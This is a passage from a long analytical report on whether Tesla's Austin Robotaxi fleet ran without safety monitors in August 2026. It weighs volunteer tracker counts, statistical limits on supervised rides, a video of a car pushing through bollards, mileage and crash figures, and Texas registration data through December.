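The two figures also cover different lengths of time. Electrek noted in May that the tracker counted cars as active if they had been seen in the last seven days, while the 54 cars appeared over two weeks. A longer period would include more cars even if the fleet were no busier. To use invented but plausible numbers, 85 logged rides in a fleet of 57 equally busy cars would include about 44 different cars, and another 85 rides in the second week would add about ten more.

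The remainder is a mixture of better data and real change. To separate the two, McKanna would have to apply his new sources to June and July as well, because the published figures aren't enough. The relabelled plates don't help much with the timing either, because if a car's label was several weeks out of date, its monitor may have left in July or earlier.

The revision therefore makes it more plausible that the Austin fleet was already unsupervised by 22 June, as Sawyer Merritt claimed that day. The best evidence against his claim was a mid-June count that still included supervised cars in Austin, but that count relied on the tracker's labels. Bloomberg's reporter did meet monitors in the weeks before 11 June, and that evidence doesn't depend on the tracker. Tesla could have removed the last regular monitors at any time between then and early August.

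Tesla would not have needed many new cars to have 54 running without monitors in August. Its whole Austin fleet was about 50 cars in the spring, so it could have taken the employees out of those and added a few more. This also fits a report from anonymous sources in *Unsupervised Tesla Robotaxis numbers in Texas spike ahead of the Cybercab launch* (Ro, 2026) that Tesla was deliberately holding back driverless Model Ys in Austin because it expected the Cybercab to expand quickly.

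By 23 August the revised site showed more than 150 unsupervised cars, according to Ro. McKanna again attributed the sudden rise to how the site collects and analyses its data. Ro reasonably concluded that there may have been more than "twenty-something" such cars all summer. If so, a fault in the tracker partly explains the articles that described a stalled or shrinking fleet.

Tesla's mileage had already suggested that there were more cars than the 21 counted in July, because it implied a suspiciously high 260 miles a day for each of them. Spread over 54 cars, the same mileage is about 100 miles a day each, which is much more ordinary for a taxi. This is only a rough check, because the mileage covers six cities and the 54 cars were all in one.

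### The report of 17 cars

The Next Web's article also reports that Austin's fleet had shrunk from about 25 cars in the spring to about 17, but says this is unconfirmed. It doesn't explain how a fleet of 17 could have given rides in 54 different cars.

The 170 rides couldn't have been in 54 cars if 17 was the whole fleet during those two weeks. But the 17 matches Electrek's late-July figure for Austin, which came from the same tracker before McKanna revised it, and the 25 is the spring total for three cities. The Next Web therefore put an old figure next to a new one from the same site, and the supposed decline compares a three-city total with a figure for Austin.

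When the two figures conflict, the higher one is more reliable. Volunteers can easily miss a car, but they can count one that doesn't exist only if an administrator accepts a false plate. A few mistyped plates might get through, but they can't explain a difference of 37 cars.

The 54 cars counted over two weeks weren't necessarily all on the road together. In January, according to Electrek, McKanna's tracker had recorded 32 different Robotaxis in Austin, but usually fewer than ten were running at once. At that ratio, fewer than about 17 of the 54 cars would usually be running at once, so a rider in August could have faced a long wait even with more than 50 Robotaxis in the city.

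### An intern on the Robotaxi team

McKanna had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team. This matters because the forecasts of 2025 give readers a reason to prefer a count by an outsider. The Next Web mentioned the internship near the top of its article, and IT Home mentioned it too. Engadget left it out and told its readers that the news was not from Musk "or anyone from Tesla, which gives it more credence".

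Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in February that McKanna, a first-year student, had won the internship after building the tracker, so the connection was public six months before the count.

McKanna recently worked for Tesla and may want to work there again, which could give him a reason to please the company. He also controls every stage of the count. He chooses the site's sources, decides what makes a ride unsupervised, and gave the result to the press himself. His revision raised the count of driverless cars in the month Tesla was preparing to launch the Cybercab.

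His record suggests that he wasn't trying to favor Tesla. Electrek used his January figures to show how far Tesla was from Musk's forecast of 500 cars in Austin, and Tesla offered him an internship after he had begun publishing such numbers. During the internship, his site continued to show a small fleet that journalists described as stagnant. If he had wanted to flatter Tesla, he could have corrected the count in June, when it would have helped the company more. He also volunteered that part of the August jump came from his data, which someone seeking the biggest possible headline would have kept to himself.

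The internship may also have made the count more accurate. Someone on the Robotaxi team would probably hear whether Tesla still put monitors in its Austin cars, and would be unlikely to announce that supervised rides had stopped if colleagues knew otherwise. But if McKanna relied on what he learned at work, the news came partly from Tesla. If he kept his job and his website strictly separate, the count is independent but doesn't benefit from his inside knowledge. He has not said publicly which he did.

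An employer's confidentiality rules could also keep an intern from mentioning any exceptions he knows of, such as a few cars that still carry monitors at night. "Seemingly" is a cautious word for someone in a position to ask, but a careful person who had only a log would also choose it.

None of this suggests that McKanna invented anything. A false claim would have been easy to expose, because the app lets anyone look up a car by its plate and anyone in Austin could order a ride. One photo of an employee in the front seat would have contradicted the claim. Labelling and sampling errors are a more serious risk than dishonesty, because they could have produced the same result unintentionally.

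Engadget also wrote that people on social media corroborated the count. Riders on Reddit and X described similar trips, but their posts may not be fully independent of the count because, according to Internet Info Agency, the tracker uses AI to analyse eyewitness reports from social media. A post about an empty front seat could therefore have entered the tracker's data and then appeared to confirm that data.

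Tesla's silence about removing the last monitors is a little puzzling, because it had announced the much smaller step of 3 June, when its monitor-free cars began to cover the whole Austin area. Perhaps the company was saving its publicity for the Cybercab. It may also have wanted to keep the option of occasionally putting an employee in a car.

### How much 170 rides could prove

The calculations below are illustrations, because they require a random sample of all Robotaxi rides in Austin during those two weeks, and the logged rides were certainly not one.

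None of the 170 rides had a monitor, so the share of all rides that had one is probably below about 1.8%, the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^170 falls to 5%. The same method gave a limit of about 7% for David Moss's 42 rides in January, but that was a limit on the share of rides without a monitor, since every one of his cars had one.

A limit of 1.8% still allows for a fair number of supervised rides. If each of the 54 cars gave only ten rides a day, they gave about 7,500 in two weeks, and the log includes roughly one in 44 of them. About 130 rides could have had a monitor without any of them appearing in the log. In that case, the description of Austin as fully driverless would have been very nearly right, but not strictly true.

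The calculation also assumes that each ride is an independent observation. If Tesla assigns monitors to particular cars, a second ride in the same car adds little information, and the tracker may not have checked the front seats again. Counting cars instead of rides is safer. If the 54 cars were a random sample and none had a monitor, the limit rises to about 5.4%, or roughly three cars in a fleet of 57.

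Repeat riders could weaken the result further. AppGoblin's *Robotaxi Tracker*, an outside estimate from the spring, put the app's monthly users at about 131 across all cities, including people who only checked waiting times. Neither Engadget nor The Next Web reported how many people took the 170 rides. It could have been several dozen or only a handful. Someone who rode as often as Moss did in January could have supplied a quarter of the log in less than a week.

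The Robotaxi Tracker app encourages this with rankings for the most trips, miles and newly discovered cars, according to its App Store listing. Tesla added its own incentive on 18 August by offering riders a chance to attend the Cybercab launch, promising "More rides = better odds", as quoted by Smart Cities Dive. The contest could have affected only the last few days of the count, but those days may have contributed a disproportionately large number of rides.

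The number of riders matters most if Tesla treats some of them differently. Suppose it sent monitors mainly to new customers, who might need help with the doors or the app. Experienced customers would then see empty front seats every time, and no one could tell from a thousand of their rides whether new customers had monitors. There is no evidence that Tesla did this, but the company knows which account orders each car and decides which car to send.

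| What counts as one independent observation | Number | Highest share with a monitor that fits (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| A ride | 170 | 1.8% |
| A car | 54 | 5.4% |
| A rider, if 20 people took all the rides | 20 | 14% |
| A night ride, if eight of the 170 were at night | 8 | 31%, for night rides only |

The last two rows use invented numbers, because the breakdown by rider and hour is not public. The night-time row shows that a large total can reveal little about a small part of the service. Robotaxis in Austin have run around the clock since December 2025, but the enthusiasts who log rides probably take few of them at night. If only eight of the logged rides took place at night, almost a third of all night rides could have had a monitor without it being surprising that none of those eight did.

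The log may also underrepresent the outer parts of the service area, which Tesla more than doubled in June. People who ride for fun may well stay near the centre, where cars arrive sooner. If Tesla kept employees in the cars that served Manor or the airport, a log of mostly downtown trips would miss most of those cars. Tesla has supervised particular kinds of trips more closely before, as it did with highway trips in September 2025.

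### Estimating the size of the fleet

The log also allows a rough estimate of how many cars are missing from it. If a fleet has *N* cars and each is equally likely to turn up, the expected number of different cars in 170 rides is *N*(1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^170). This equals 54 when *N* is about 57. With an average of three logged rides per car, only about three cars would not have appeared.

If riders were matched with cars at random, the chance that a single supervised car in a fleet of 57 never appeared in 170 rides would be (56/57)^170, or about 5%. In that case, the log would be strong evidence that no car was supervised.

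But taxis aren't equally busy. Some spend days in the workshop, and others wait in quiet suburbs. If 40 busy cars in a fleet of 94 gave nine-tenths of the logged rides and the other cars shared the rest, the expected number of different cars in 170 rides would again be about 54. So the same log fits a fleet of 57 or one of 94, depending on how evenly the rides are spread.

The higher number may be close to correct. On 18 August an X user, Abhimanyu Yadav, posted a photo of a new plate in Austin and called it "the 94th unsupervised one". Engadget included the post in its article but did not compare it with the article's figure of 54 cars. The two figures can both be correct, because Yadav's is a running total that may include cars Tesla no longer used, and the log covers only two weeks.

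McKanna could narrow the range by counting how many cars appear in his log exactly once and how many appear exactly twice. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many species they have missed in a forest. They square the number seen once, divide by twice the number seen twice, and add the result to the total seen. If 15 cars had appeared once and eight had appeared twice, the estimate would be 54 + 15²/(2 × 8), or about 68 cars. This estimate still tends to be too low when some cars are used much less than others, because the rarely used cars are unlikely to appear in the log at all.

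Users who compete to discover new plates push the estimate slightly the other way. If they cancel a familiar car and order again hoping for a new one, their rides include more different cars than chance would produce, and the fleet looks larger than it is. Repeat bookings in the same neighbourhood make it look smaller, because the nearest car is often the one that just dropped the rider off. These repeat bookings are probably more common than the cancellations.

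### How supervised rides could have escaped

Automatic logging misses cancelled rides. A rider who hopes for an empty car can see an employee in the front seat before getting in, and if the rider cancels at the kerb, the app has no trip to log. By August most users had probably had their first ride without a monitor and had less reason to be choosy, so cancellations may have kept a few supervised rides out of the log, but not many.

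Dates are a smaller problem. When a user leaves the date of a hand-entered ride blank, the site fills in the current day, so a ride from July could end up in the August count. That couldn't hide a supervised ride from August. If anything, it could have added an older supervised ride to McKanna's count, which contained no supervised rides.

The count can also miss rides in new cars. The *Methodology* page describes a system in which users can only log rides in cars already listed in the tracker, so a ride in a newly registered Model Y can't be logged until somebody submits its plate. Tesla might well put a monitor in a new car for its first few days, so some of the missed rides may have been supervised. Automatic logging may have removed this delay, but McKanna has not published the details.

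The car's label is still the most likely reason a supervised ride would be counted as unsupervised, because the error can happen without anyone doing anything unusual. A rider takes a trip with an employee in the front, the phone logs it, and the rider never opens the tracker to correct the badge. Many riders would have to do this to hide a fleet that was still largely supervised, but perhaps two or three would be enough to hide a car in which Tesla occasionally put a monitor to test new software.

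## What riders and onlookers recorded in August 2026

Sightings by people unconnected to his tracker would make McKanna's count much stronger, but few accounts from August are specific enough to examine. Engadget wrote that "folks on social media" corroborated the count, but reproduced only one post, Abhimanyu Yadav's of 18 August about the "94th unsupervised" licence plate. The Next Web mentioned riders on Reddit and X without naming or quoting any.

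### The 94th plate

The post doesn't explain how Yadav knew the car ran without a monitor, who kept the total, or whether a chase car was nearby. A bystander can read a plate and perhaps see two empty front seats, but only for a moment.

It is also unclear whether all 94 cars were in Austin, where Yadav saw the new plate. McKanna's 54 Austin cars and the roughly 30 he reported in Dallas and Houston add up to about 84, and a few in Florida could bring the total to 94.

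If the total of 94 plates covers only Austin, it most likely exceeds the 54 cars that gave rides within two weeks because it is a running total that never falls. A car's plate stays on the list even if Tesla sends the car to the workshop for a month, moves it to Houston or retires it. In May, the tracker's Austin page listed 48 cars that carried riders and 56 inactive ones, according to CleanTechnica, so a list of every plate would have been more than twice as long as a list of working cars. At that ratio, 94 plates would mean only about 43 working cars. The true number could be higher, as the 54 cars show, because a list of monitor-free cars could start only in January and had less time to accumulate old plates.

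Yadav's number may well have come from Robotaxi Tracker, since one person would struggle to find 94 cars and the tracker's users compete to discover new plates. If it did, the post adds one photographed plate to McKanna's evidence and otherwise repeats it. If Yadav kept a separate list, the number is good independent evidence that the fleet running without monitors was much larger than the 28 cars on the tracker's page the week before.

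Neither possibility supports the claim that supervised rides had stopped, because even a long list of cars without monitors doesn't show how many other cars still had an employee inside.

### Riders and reporters

The Verge also thought that riders' posts supported the change, according to The Next Web. A rider can reliably report whether a monitor sat in the front of one car on one trip, but not whether the whole fleet had changed. People on X had been wrong or premature about this before. Sawyer Merritt had called the Austin fleet unsupervised in June, when the tracker still listed cars with monitors.

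None of the coverage mentions a rider looking for a chase car in August. In March, The Road to Autonomy's staff noted that nobody was following them. Riders may have stopped wondering about chase cars by August, so their silence is poor evidence that the cars were gone.

No news organisation appears to have published a reporter's own ride in Austin that month. Even a few rides would have been useful. Bloomberg's reporter met a monitor on three of ten rides in late May and early June. If three rides in ten had still been supervised in August, the chance of taking ten rides without meeting a monitor would have been 0.7^10, or about 3%. Ten such rides couldn't have ruled out an occasional monitor, but they would have been independent of the tracker and its enthusiasts.

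### Reports of a monitor

The closest thing to a contrary report is a post on X by the account Whole Mars Catalog on 7 August. According to *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026), on the blog of the accessory seller Basenor, the post gave new operating hours of 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. and called it a "major buzzkill" to get a supervised car. Basenor inferred that Tesla had been using monitored cars late at night and had shortened the hours so that riders would stop getting them.

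Basenor doesn't report where this happened. It gives the previous closing time as 2 a.m., which doesn't fit Austin, where the service had run around the clock since December 2025. Either the blog has the old hours wrong or the post was about another city. The Bay Area is unlikely, because every car there has a driver and a rider would have no reason to be disappointed to find one.

Whole Mars Catalog posted at 7:39 a.m. Austin time, so any late-night ride that prompted the complaint took place no later than the early hours of 7 August, around the start of McKanna's two weeks or before it. If that ride was in Austin, the complaint and the count are easy to reconcile, because Tesla could have ended supervised rides there by closing during the hours when it still used monitors. The small number of night rides in McKanna's log would then be less of a problem, because there would have been no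 rides after 10 p.m. to record.

Basenor's *Austin's Robotaxi Ramp-Up* (2026), from early September, makes the broader claim that most of the Model Ys on the Texas register carried safety monitors. If someone had observed this, it would be a serious objection to the August reports, but the blog gives no source, and the register doesn't record who sits in a car. A month earlier, Basenor had described the Austin service as entirely free of safety drivers. Both statements can be true only if the monitors were in other Texas cities or in cars that weren't giving rides.

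No rider appears to have published a photo or description of a safety monitor in an identified Austin Robotaxi in August. For most of the month, this is weak evidence that the cars had no monitors, because riders had little reason to post about a ride with an employee in the front. The evidence is somewhat stronger after 20 August, because several outlets had by then reported that Austin was driverless, and a photo of a monitor would have contradicted them.

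### The ride through the plastic posts

In the best-documented ride of the month, a Robotaxi drove through a row of plastic posts in Austin. A video of it appeared on Reddit on Monday 17 August, and Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) described it the next day. The user who posted it, bladerskb, is one of "a small handful" of people who regularly ride in Tesla's driverless cars in Texas and film them, according to Electrek. According to The Next Web, the video was filmed two days before the news of McKanna's count, which would place the ride within the two weeks he counted. Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" dates from 22 July, so the ride doesn't contradict it.

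The Model Y turned right into a kerb extension, a triangle of road at the corner closed off by flexible posts. It stopped at the posts, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and waited. Then it pushed its way out with an audible thud and carried on down the street, and the passenger said, "It hit em, it hit em."

Nobody was hurt. In *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, Potter thought the damage was probably limited to scuffed plastic, because such bollards are made to bend.

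Accounts of the video differ on whether the car reversed. Electrek reports that it backed up, Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) says it was "unable to reverse out", and Potter describes it creeping forward instead of backing out. These accounts can all be right if the car rolled back a little but not far enough to leave the triangle.

The rider filmed from the front passenger seat and the driver's seat was empty, so the video accounts for both front seats. For this single ride, the video is better evidence than an entry in McKanna's log, because anyone can replay it, whereas the tracker deletes its pictures after approval. The video also comes from someone who was not showing Tesla at its best.

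The video also shows that the car made an error that nobody inside prevented. A rider can't steer the car out of a closed corner. An employee at the wheel would presumably have reversed out or avoided the turn. A monitor in the passenger seat could have pressed the stop button before the final push, but someone else would still have had to move the car from behind a row of posts.

The video was filmed from the front seat with the camera pointed at the posts, so it doesn't show whether a chase car was behind. None of the articles describes anyone walking up to help, but according to Potter the car waited only a few seconds, which is hardly long enough for a crew to park and get out.

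### Whether remote staff were involved

Electrek said it was impossible to tell from the video whether a remote employee was involved, and TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* also left this open. An employee could have suggested the path through the posts, approved one the software proposed, or driven the car.

The car's movements closely fit Tesla's rules for remote help, so an employee may have been controlling it. A series of remote nudges could look like the creeping in the video. The car was stationary before it pushed through, as it must be before an employee can drive it, and no description suggests that it then exceeded the 10 mph limit. Remote drivers had already hit a fence and a barricade in Austin, so a human driver would not necessarily have avoided the posts.

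The short wait makes help from a remote employee less likely. The car's request has to reach the employee, who then has to work out from the cameras that the car is inside a closed corner and choose a way out. A few seconds is very little time for this, although the car may have sent its request when it first stopped, and Tesla doesn't publish its response times. It is somewhat more likely that the software kept changing its plan.

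Two records could settle the question. One is the original footage of the car's front screen. If the SELF-DRIVING label stayed on throughout, an employee probably didn't drive the car, but may still have given advice. The other is a federal crash report, if Tesla filed one. Electrek thought Tesla could choose whether to file. Tesla reported nine crashes of cars without safety monitors for August across all its cities, but the published totals don't show whether this ride was one of them.

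### Missing map data or unrecognised posts

Reddit users spotted the Texas Orthopedics building in the video and used it to find the corner on Google Maps. Street View images show the posts there in February 2024. The Driven's *Not quite impeccable* (2026) relays a claim from Reddit that they had been there for "at least 3 years". The two dates don't conflict, because the images show only that the posts were there by February 2024, and both rule out recent roadworks as an excuse.

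TechRadar took the age of the posts as a sign that the problem was mapping rather than sensors. Waymo's cars use a detailed map prepared in advance, and a reasonably recent one would have shown this corner as closed. Tesla doesn't use such maps, so its software must work out the road layout as it drives. The Next Web made the same point about maps, but concluded that the car had failed to identify a fixed obstacle.

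Electrek disagreed with that last step, arguing that the car had clearly detected the posts, because it stopped for them several times, and had misread the closed triangle as a right-turn lane. The stops show that the car detected something in its way, but not when. It might have recognised the posts only after committing to the turn, or it might have detected each post correctly without interpreting the row as marking a closed area.

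A missing map can't be the whole explanation, because a driver from out of town has no map of the corner either and still goes around the posts. A map would have given the car a second chance to avoid the turn after its cameras, or the software that interprets their images, got the road wrong.

Doug T, an Electrek reader, looked at the junction on Google Maps and suspected that the mistake began much earlier. Doug T thought the car must have driven along a shoulder with diagonal hatching for about a quarter of a mile, which takes half a minute at 30 mph. If so, the software misread painted markings on an open road well before the car reached the posts. But this is a guess from a map, and confirming it would require footage of the approach.

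Neither theory explains why the car drove through posts it had stopped for. In a forum thread started by KayLeadfoot, a commenter pointed out that backing out would have meant reversing across a pedestrian crossing, which the commenter believed was illegal in Austin. Another warned that reversing with a flexible post trapped underneath can damage a car. Once the car was inside the triangle, driving slowly through the plastic posts may have been an acceptable way out, though the first commenter doubted that the software had reasoned this way.

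The video doesn't establish Electrek's more alarming conclusion that the car "can't tell plastic from concrete". The software may have classified the posts as flexible and allowed the contact, or it may have misjudged the gap between them. How it would respond to a concrete bollard is unknown.

The explanations predict different behaviour from other Robotaxis at the same corner, and they would leave different traces in Tesla's own data.

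| Explanation | What other Robotaxis would do at this corner | What Tesla's data would show |
|---|---|---|
| The software took the closed triangle for a lane, and no map corrected it | Often make the same turn, even in good light | Posts detected early, but a turn lane drawn through them |
| The software recognised the posts too late | Usually go around, but fail in glare or behind a tall vehicle | No posts until just before the car stopped |
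| The software judged the posts safe to push through | Do the same if they get stuck there, and at similar posts elsewhere | A planned path that accepted contact |
| A remote employee chose the way out | Show no particular pattern in how they get out | A remote session, with the time of each command |

Riders could run the test in the middle column by booking several trips that turn right at the junction at different times of day. The test would have worked best before 17 August. Once the video had spread, Tesla could have fixed how its cars handled that corner or routed them away from it, so correct turns in September would not show what had gone wrong in August. Older recordings of Robotaxis at the junction would be more useful, and the few people who regularly film their rides may already have some.

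## September 2026 onward: cars without steering wheels and later counts

ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026) reports that Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs on Austin's streets on Thursday 3 September 2026, two weeks after Engadget's article. These gold two-seaters have no steering wheel or brake pedal, so nobody inside can drive them. Musk did not attend the launch event, which TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* describes as quiet.

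Tesla didn't say how many Cybercabs had joined the service. TechRadar cites Texas records that listed 420 Tesla vehicles, 45 of them Cybercabs. If the list included every Cybercab that carried riders, the "dozens" in service numbered at most 45.

### What a missing steering wheel rules out

Tesla also runs human-supervised Cybercabs with a steering wheel and brake pedals, so a passer-by still has to look through the window to tell whether anyone could be driving. Loynds reports that these supervised cars had crashed in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa by mid-November.

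An employee riding in a Cybercab without controls couldn't steer, but could still hold a stop button, as the monitors in the passenger seat did in 2025. A monitor would be easy to notice because the car has only two seats, so two passengers couldn't ride together.

A chase car can follow a Cybercab as easily as a Model Y, and remote driving doesn't depend on a steering wheel because the commands reach the car electronically. Motorhead includes a video of an Austin police officer talking to what it calls a Cybercab teleoperator. Remote staff evidently attended to these cars too, but the conversation doesn't show that they were driving one.

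The Cybercab launch gives modest, indirect support to the view that the Model Ys carrying riders in August ran without supervision. It would be a little odd for Tesla to trust its software alone in a new model while still putting employees in the familiar one. But Model Ys have a wheel, pedals and room for an employee, so Tesla could have kept monitors in some of them whatever it did with the Cybercab. Tesla may also take risks for a launch that it avoids in everyday service.

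The Cybercab also faces a federal review. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified the Cybercab. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for more time and got 30 days, which moved the deadline to 30 October. The review could affect whether Cybercabs stay on the road, but it concerns how Tesla built and certified the car, not who supervises it.

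### One million unsupervised miles

On the day of the launch, Tesla announced that its Robotaxis had driven one million miles without supervision. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) compares this with the 22 July figure of 380,000 miles. The difference is 620,000 miles in 43 days, or about 14,400 miles a day.

| Cars | Where the number comes from | Miles per car per day |
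|---|---|---|
| 28 | Robotaxi Tracker, six markets, early August | 515 |
| 84 | McKanna's figures for Austin, Dallas and Houston, mid-August | 172 |
| 150 | Robotaxi Tracker after its revision, 23 August | 96 |
| 200 | Robotaxi Tracker, six cities, 3 September, in ABC News | 72 |

A taxi that averaged 20 mph would need nearly 26 hours a day to cover 515 miles, so either the early August count was much too low or the fleet grew very quickly afterwards. The same taxi would cover 172 miles in less than nine hours, a busy but ordinary day. Tesla's total, which doesn't depend on riders' logs, therefore fits McKanna's revised figures far better than his old ones.

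Tesla did not specify whether the million miles included tests or empty trips between riders. This affects estimates of how many cars served the public. If a third of the miles were tests, 84 cars would have averaged only about 115 miles a day in service. Either way, Tesla's claim implies that no monitor was on board, provided the company used "unsupervised" in its usual sense.

The miles also grew faster than Tesla had forecast in July. At exactly 10% a week, the fleet would have added about 330,000 miles by 3 September, but it added nearly twice that. Tesla may have removed monitors from cars that were already giving rides, which would immediately shift those cars' mileage from the supervised total to the unsupervised one. But new cars in new cities would also raise the total, and Musk had said "more than" 10%.

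Crash reports also suggest a jump in August. Tesla reported nine crashes that month in cars without a monitor, up from three a month from May to July, according to Motorhead. On the same rough growth assumptions, those cars drove perhaps 165,000 miles in July and 450,000 in August, so crashes and miles both roughly tripled. Both sets of numbers come from Tesla, but filing a false report with a federal regulator would be riskier than rounding up a number at a launch party.

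The fleet had far fewer crashes per mile in September than in August, although Motorhead presents September as part of the same surge. 苏 puts the driverless total at nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about two million miles) by the end of September, so the fleet drove roughly a million miles that month, with six crashes. That crash count could still rise. *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* (Condon, 2026) notes that regulators were investigating why Tesla had apparently failed to report crashes promptly.

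None of this evidence covers Austin alone. James (2026) pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla gave no breakdown by city with the million-mile announcement. James also wrote that "most" operations outside the Bay Area now ran without monitors, so any of the six cities could have had exceptions.

Tesla's October safety report provides some evidence. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-generated brief, gives a total of 4.99 million kilometres, about 3.1 million miles, by 18 October. The brief mentions California, where Tesla's cars all have drivers, but the total is too small to include every supervised ride and is consistent with the two million miles at the end of September. Since Dallas ranked second with about 608,000 of those miles, Austin must have supplied at least a fifth of the total.

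DoNews also relays a claim of zero injuries, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's own filings. Motorhead found a driverless crash in those filings that sent someone to hospital in August or September. The claim may use a narrower definition of injury, or the software that wrote the brief may have garbled it.

### Eight active cars in Austin

*Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported on 22 September that the tracker had recorded eight cars carrying riders in Austin over the previous seven days. The number had passed 100 early in the month. Lambert concluded that the fleet was back to roughly its June 2025 starting size.

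The article contains a better explanation for most of the fall. Tesla had invited supporters and influencers to Austin for the launch, and they stopped posting videos once they went home. People who film rides are also the most likely to log them. If volunteers log ten rides in a week, the tracker can't record more than ten cars, however many are on the road.

Tesla's mileage makes an Austin fleet of only eight cars almost impossible. From 3 to 30 September, the cars without monitors covered about 37,000 miles a day across all cities. If Austin supplied a fifth of that, eight cars would each have driven more than 900 miles a day. Austin's share may have been smaller, since other cities joined later and were catching up, but even a tenth would mean about 460 miles per car. Either the volunteers missed most of the working cars, or a great many cars were driving around Austin empty.

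In October, Tesla said it had more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin, while the Texas register listed 319 statewide. The two figures are consistent, because Austin was then the only city where the public could ride in a Cybercab. Tesla also builds the model just outside Austin, so its count for the city may include some cars that had only just been built.

The fleet probably didn't grow from eight cars to 300 in about three weeks. The register's total and Tesla's both include a Cybercab as soon as Tesla registers it, but the tracker's weekly count can't include it until a rider who uses the tracker happens to get it. If a car sits at a depot for ten days after registration, it will be missing from the tracker's count for at least that long. Tesla was also adding cars quickly. The register listed 67 Cybercabs on 22 September and 573 by the end of October.

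### What an entry in the Texas register proves

Texas authorises driverless taxi services based on each company's own assurances, and the list of cars works similarly. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) describes it as a list that Tesla maintains itself, with the state's permission.

According to 凤凰网, 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y were added to the register together at 3:45 p.m. on 17 November. Tesla most likely uploaded them in a file, since nobody inspects 201 cars at once.

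An entry therefore proves that Tesla has identified a particular car to the state and placed it under its authorisation. It is good evidence that the car exists, but not that it is in service.

The register provides an upper limit for August. Lambert reports 476 registered Teslas on 22 September, 285 more than thirty days earlier, so about 191 were registered around 23 August. That is more than twice the 84 or so cars in McKanna's figures for that month. The other hundred or so may have been waiting to enter service, or giving rides that no volunteer logged. Some could have carried monitors, but if many had been giving supervised rides in Austin, at least one would probably have appeared among McKanna's 170.

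Tesla can also register cars much faster than it puts them into service. A copy of the register from 1 September listed 314 Teslas, and by the time TechRadar wrote on 4 September there were 420. Both counts included 45 Cybercabs, so Tesla had added 106 Model Ys in about three days.

Hale's headline is that riders had spotted fewer than half of the registered Cybercabs, 518 of 1,107. But Tesla had added 285 of the 1,107 on 26 November, three days before the article appeared. Riders had logged as many as 63% of the 822 that were already on the list. That is a fairly high share, given that the list keeps growing and the volunteers can't be everywhere, and it suggests that Tesla puts most registered Cybercabs on the road within weeks.

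| Date in 2026 | Vehicles | What the figure counts | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | More than 200 | Unsupervised cars on the tracker | Six cities | ABC News |
| Early September | More than 100 | Cars seen carrying riders | Austin | Lambert |
| 4 September | 420 (45 Cybercabs) | Registered cars | Texas | TechRadar |
| 22 September | 476 (67 Cybercabs) | Registered cars | Texas | Lambert |
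| 22 September | 179 | Registered cars seen in the past 30 days | Texas register | Lambert |
| 22 September | 8 | Cars seen carrying riders in the past 7 days | Austin | Lambert |
| 17 November | 1,507 (773 Cybercabs) | Registered cars | Texas | 凤凰网 |
| 29 November | 1,107 | Registered Cybercabs | Texas | Hale |
| 29 November | 518 | Registered Cybercabs that riders have logged | Texas register | Hale |
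| 2 December | More than 1,300 | Whole fleet on the tracker | All cities | Kothari |

凤凰网 reports that Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use, with deliveries due to start in December in the Texas cities where Robotaxi operates. After that, a two-seater with no steering wheel may be privately owned, which will make it harder to count Robotaxis by eye.

### Monitors and opening hours in the autumn

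By December the service was many times larger than in August. The Cybercab was carrying riders in Dallas as well as Austin, with Miami to follow on 10 December, according to Kothari. On 2 December Tesla announced that it had reached 10 million autonomous miles, which implies about 153,000 miles a day since 18 October if all of them were driven without a monitor. With 1,300 cars, that is about 118 miles per car per day. So the total is plausible without any supervised miles, though Tesla may have included some.

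No published account from these months describes a monitor returning to an Austin Robotaxi carrying riders. The supervised Cybercab that crashed in Austin shows that Tesla employees still rode in some cars there, but that car had a steering wheel and pedals, so it was probably a test car.

凤凰网 reports that from 11 November, Tesla's Model Ys in Dallas ran around the clock with no safety employee in the driver's seat. Tesla may have been putting employees in the cars at night until then, but DoNews gave the operating hours in October as 6 a.m. to midnight, so it is more likely that the service had been closed at night.

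Tesla's Austin service may well have been closing at night by August. That month, Basenor relayed a complaint about a 10 p.m. closing time in an unnamed city. DoNews describes the October hours as an extension and names Austin among the cities served. Loynds reports that the Cybercab service in Austin first had an 11 p.m. curfew, which Tesla dropped when it moved to 24-hour service everywhere. If Austin was closing at night in August, the cars McKanna counted worked only during the day and evening, and Tesla had not yet shown that it could run them overnight without a monitor.
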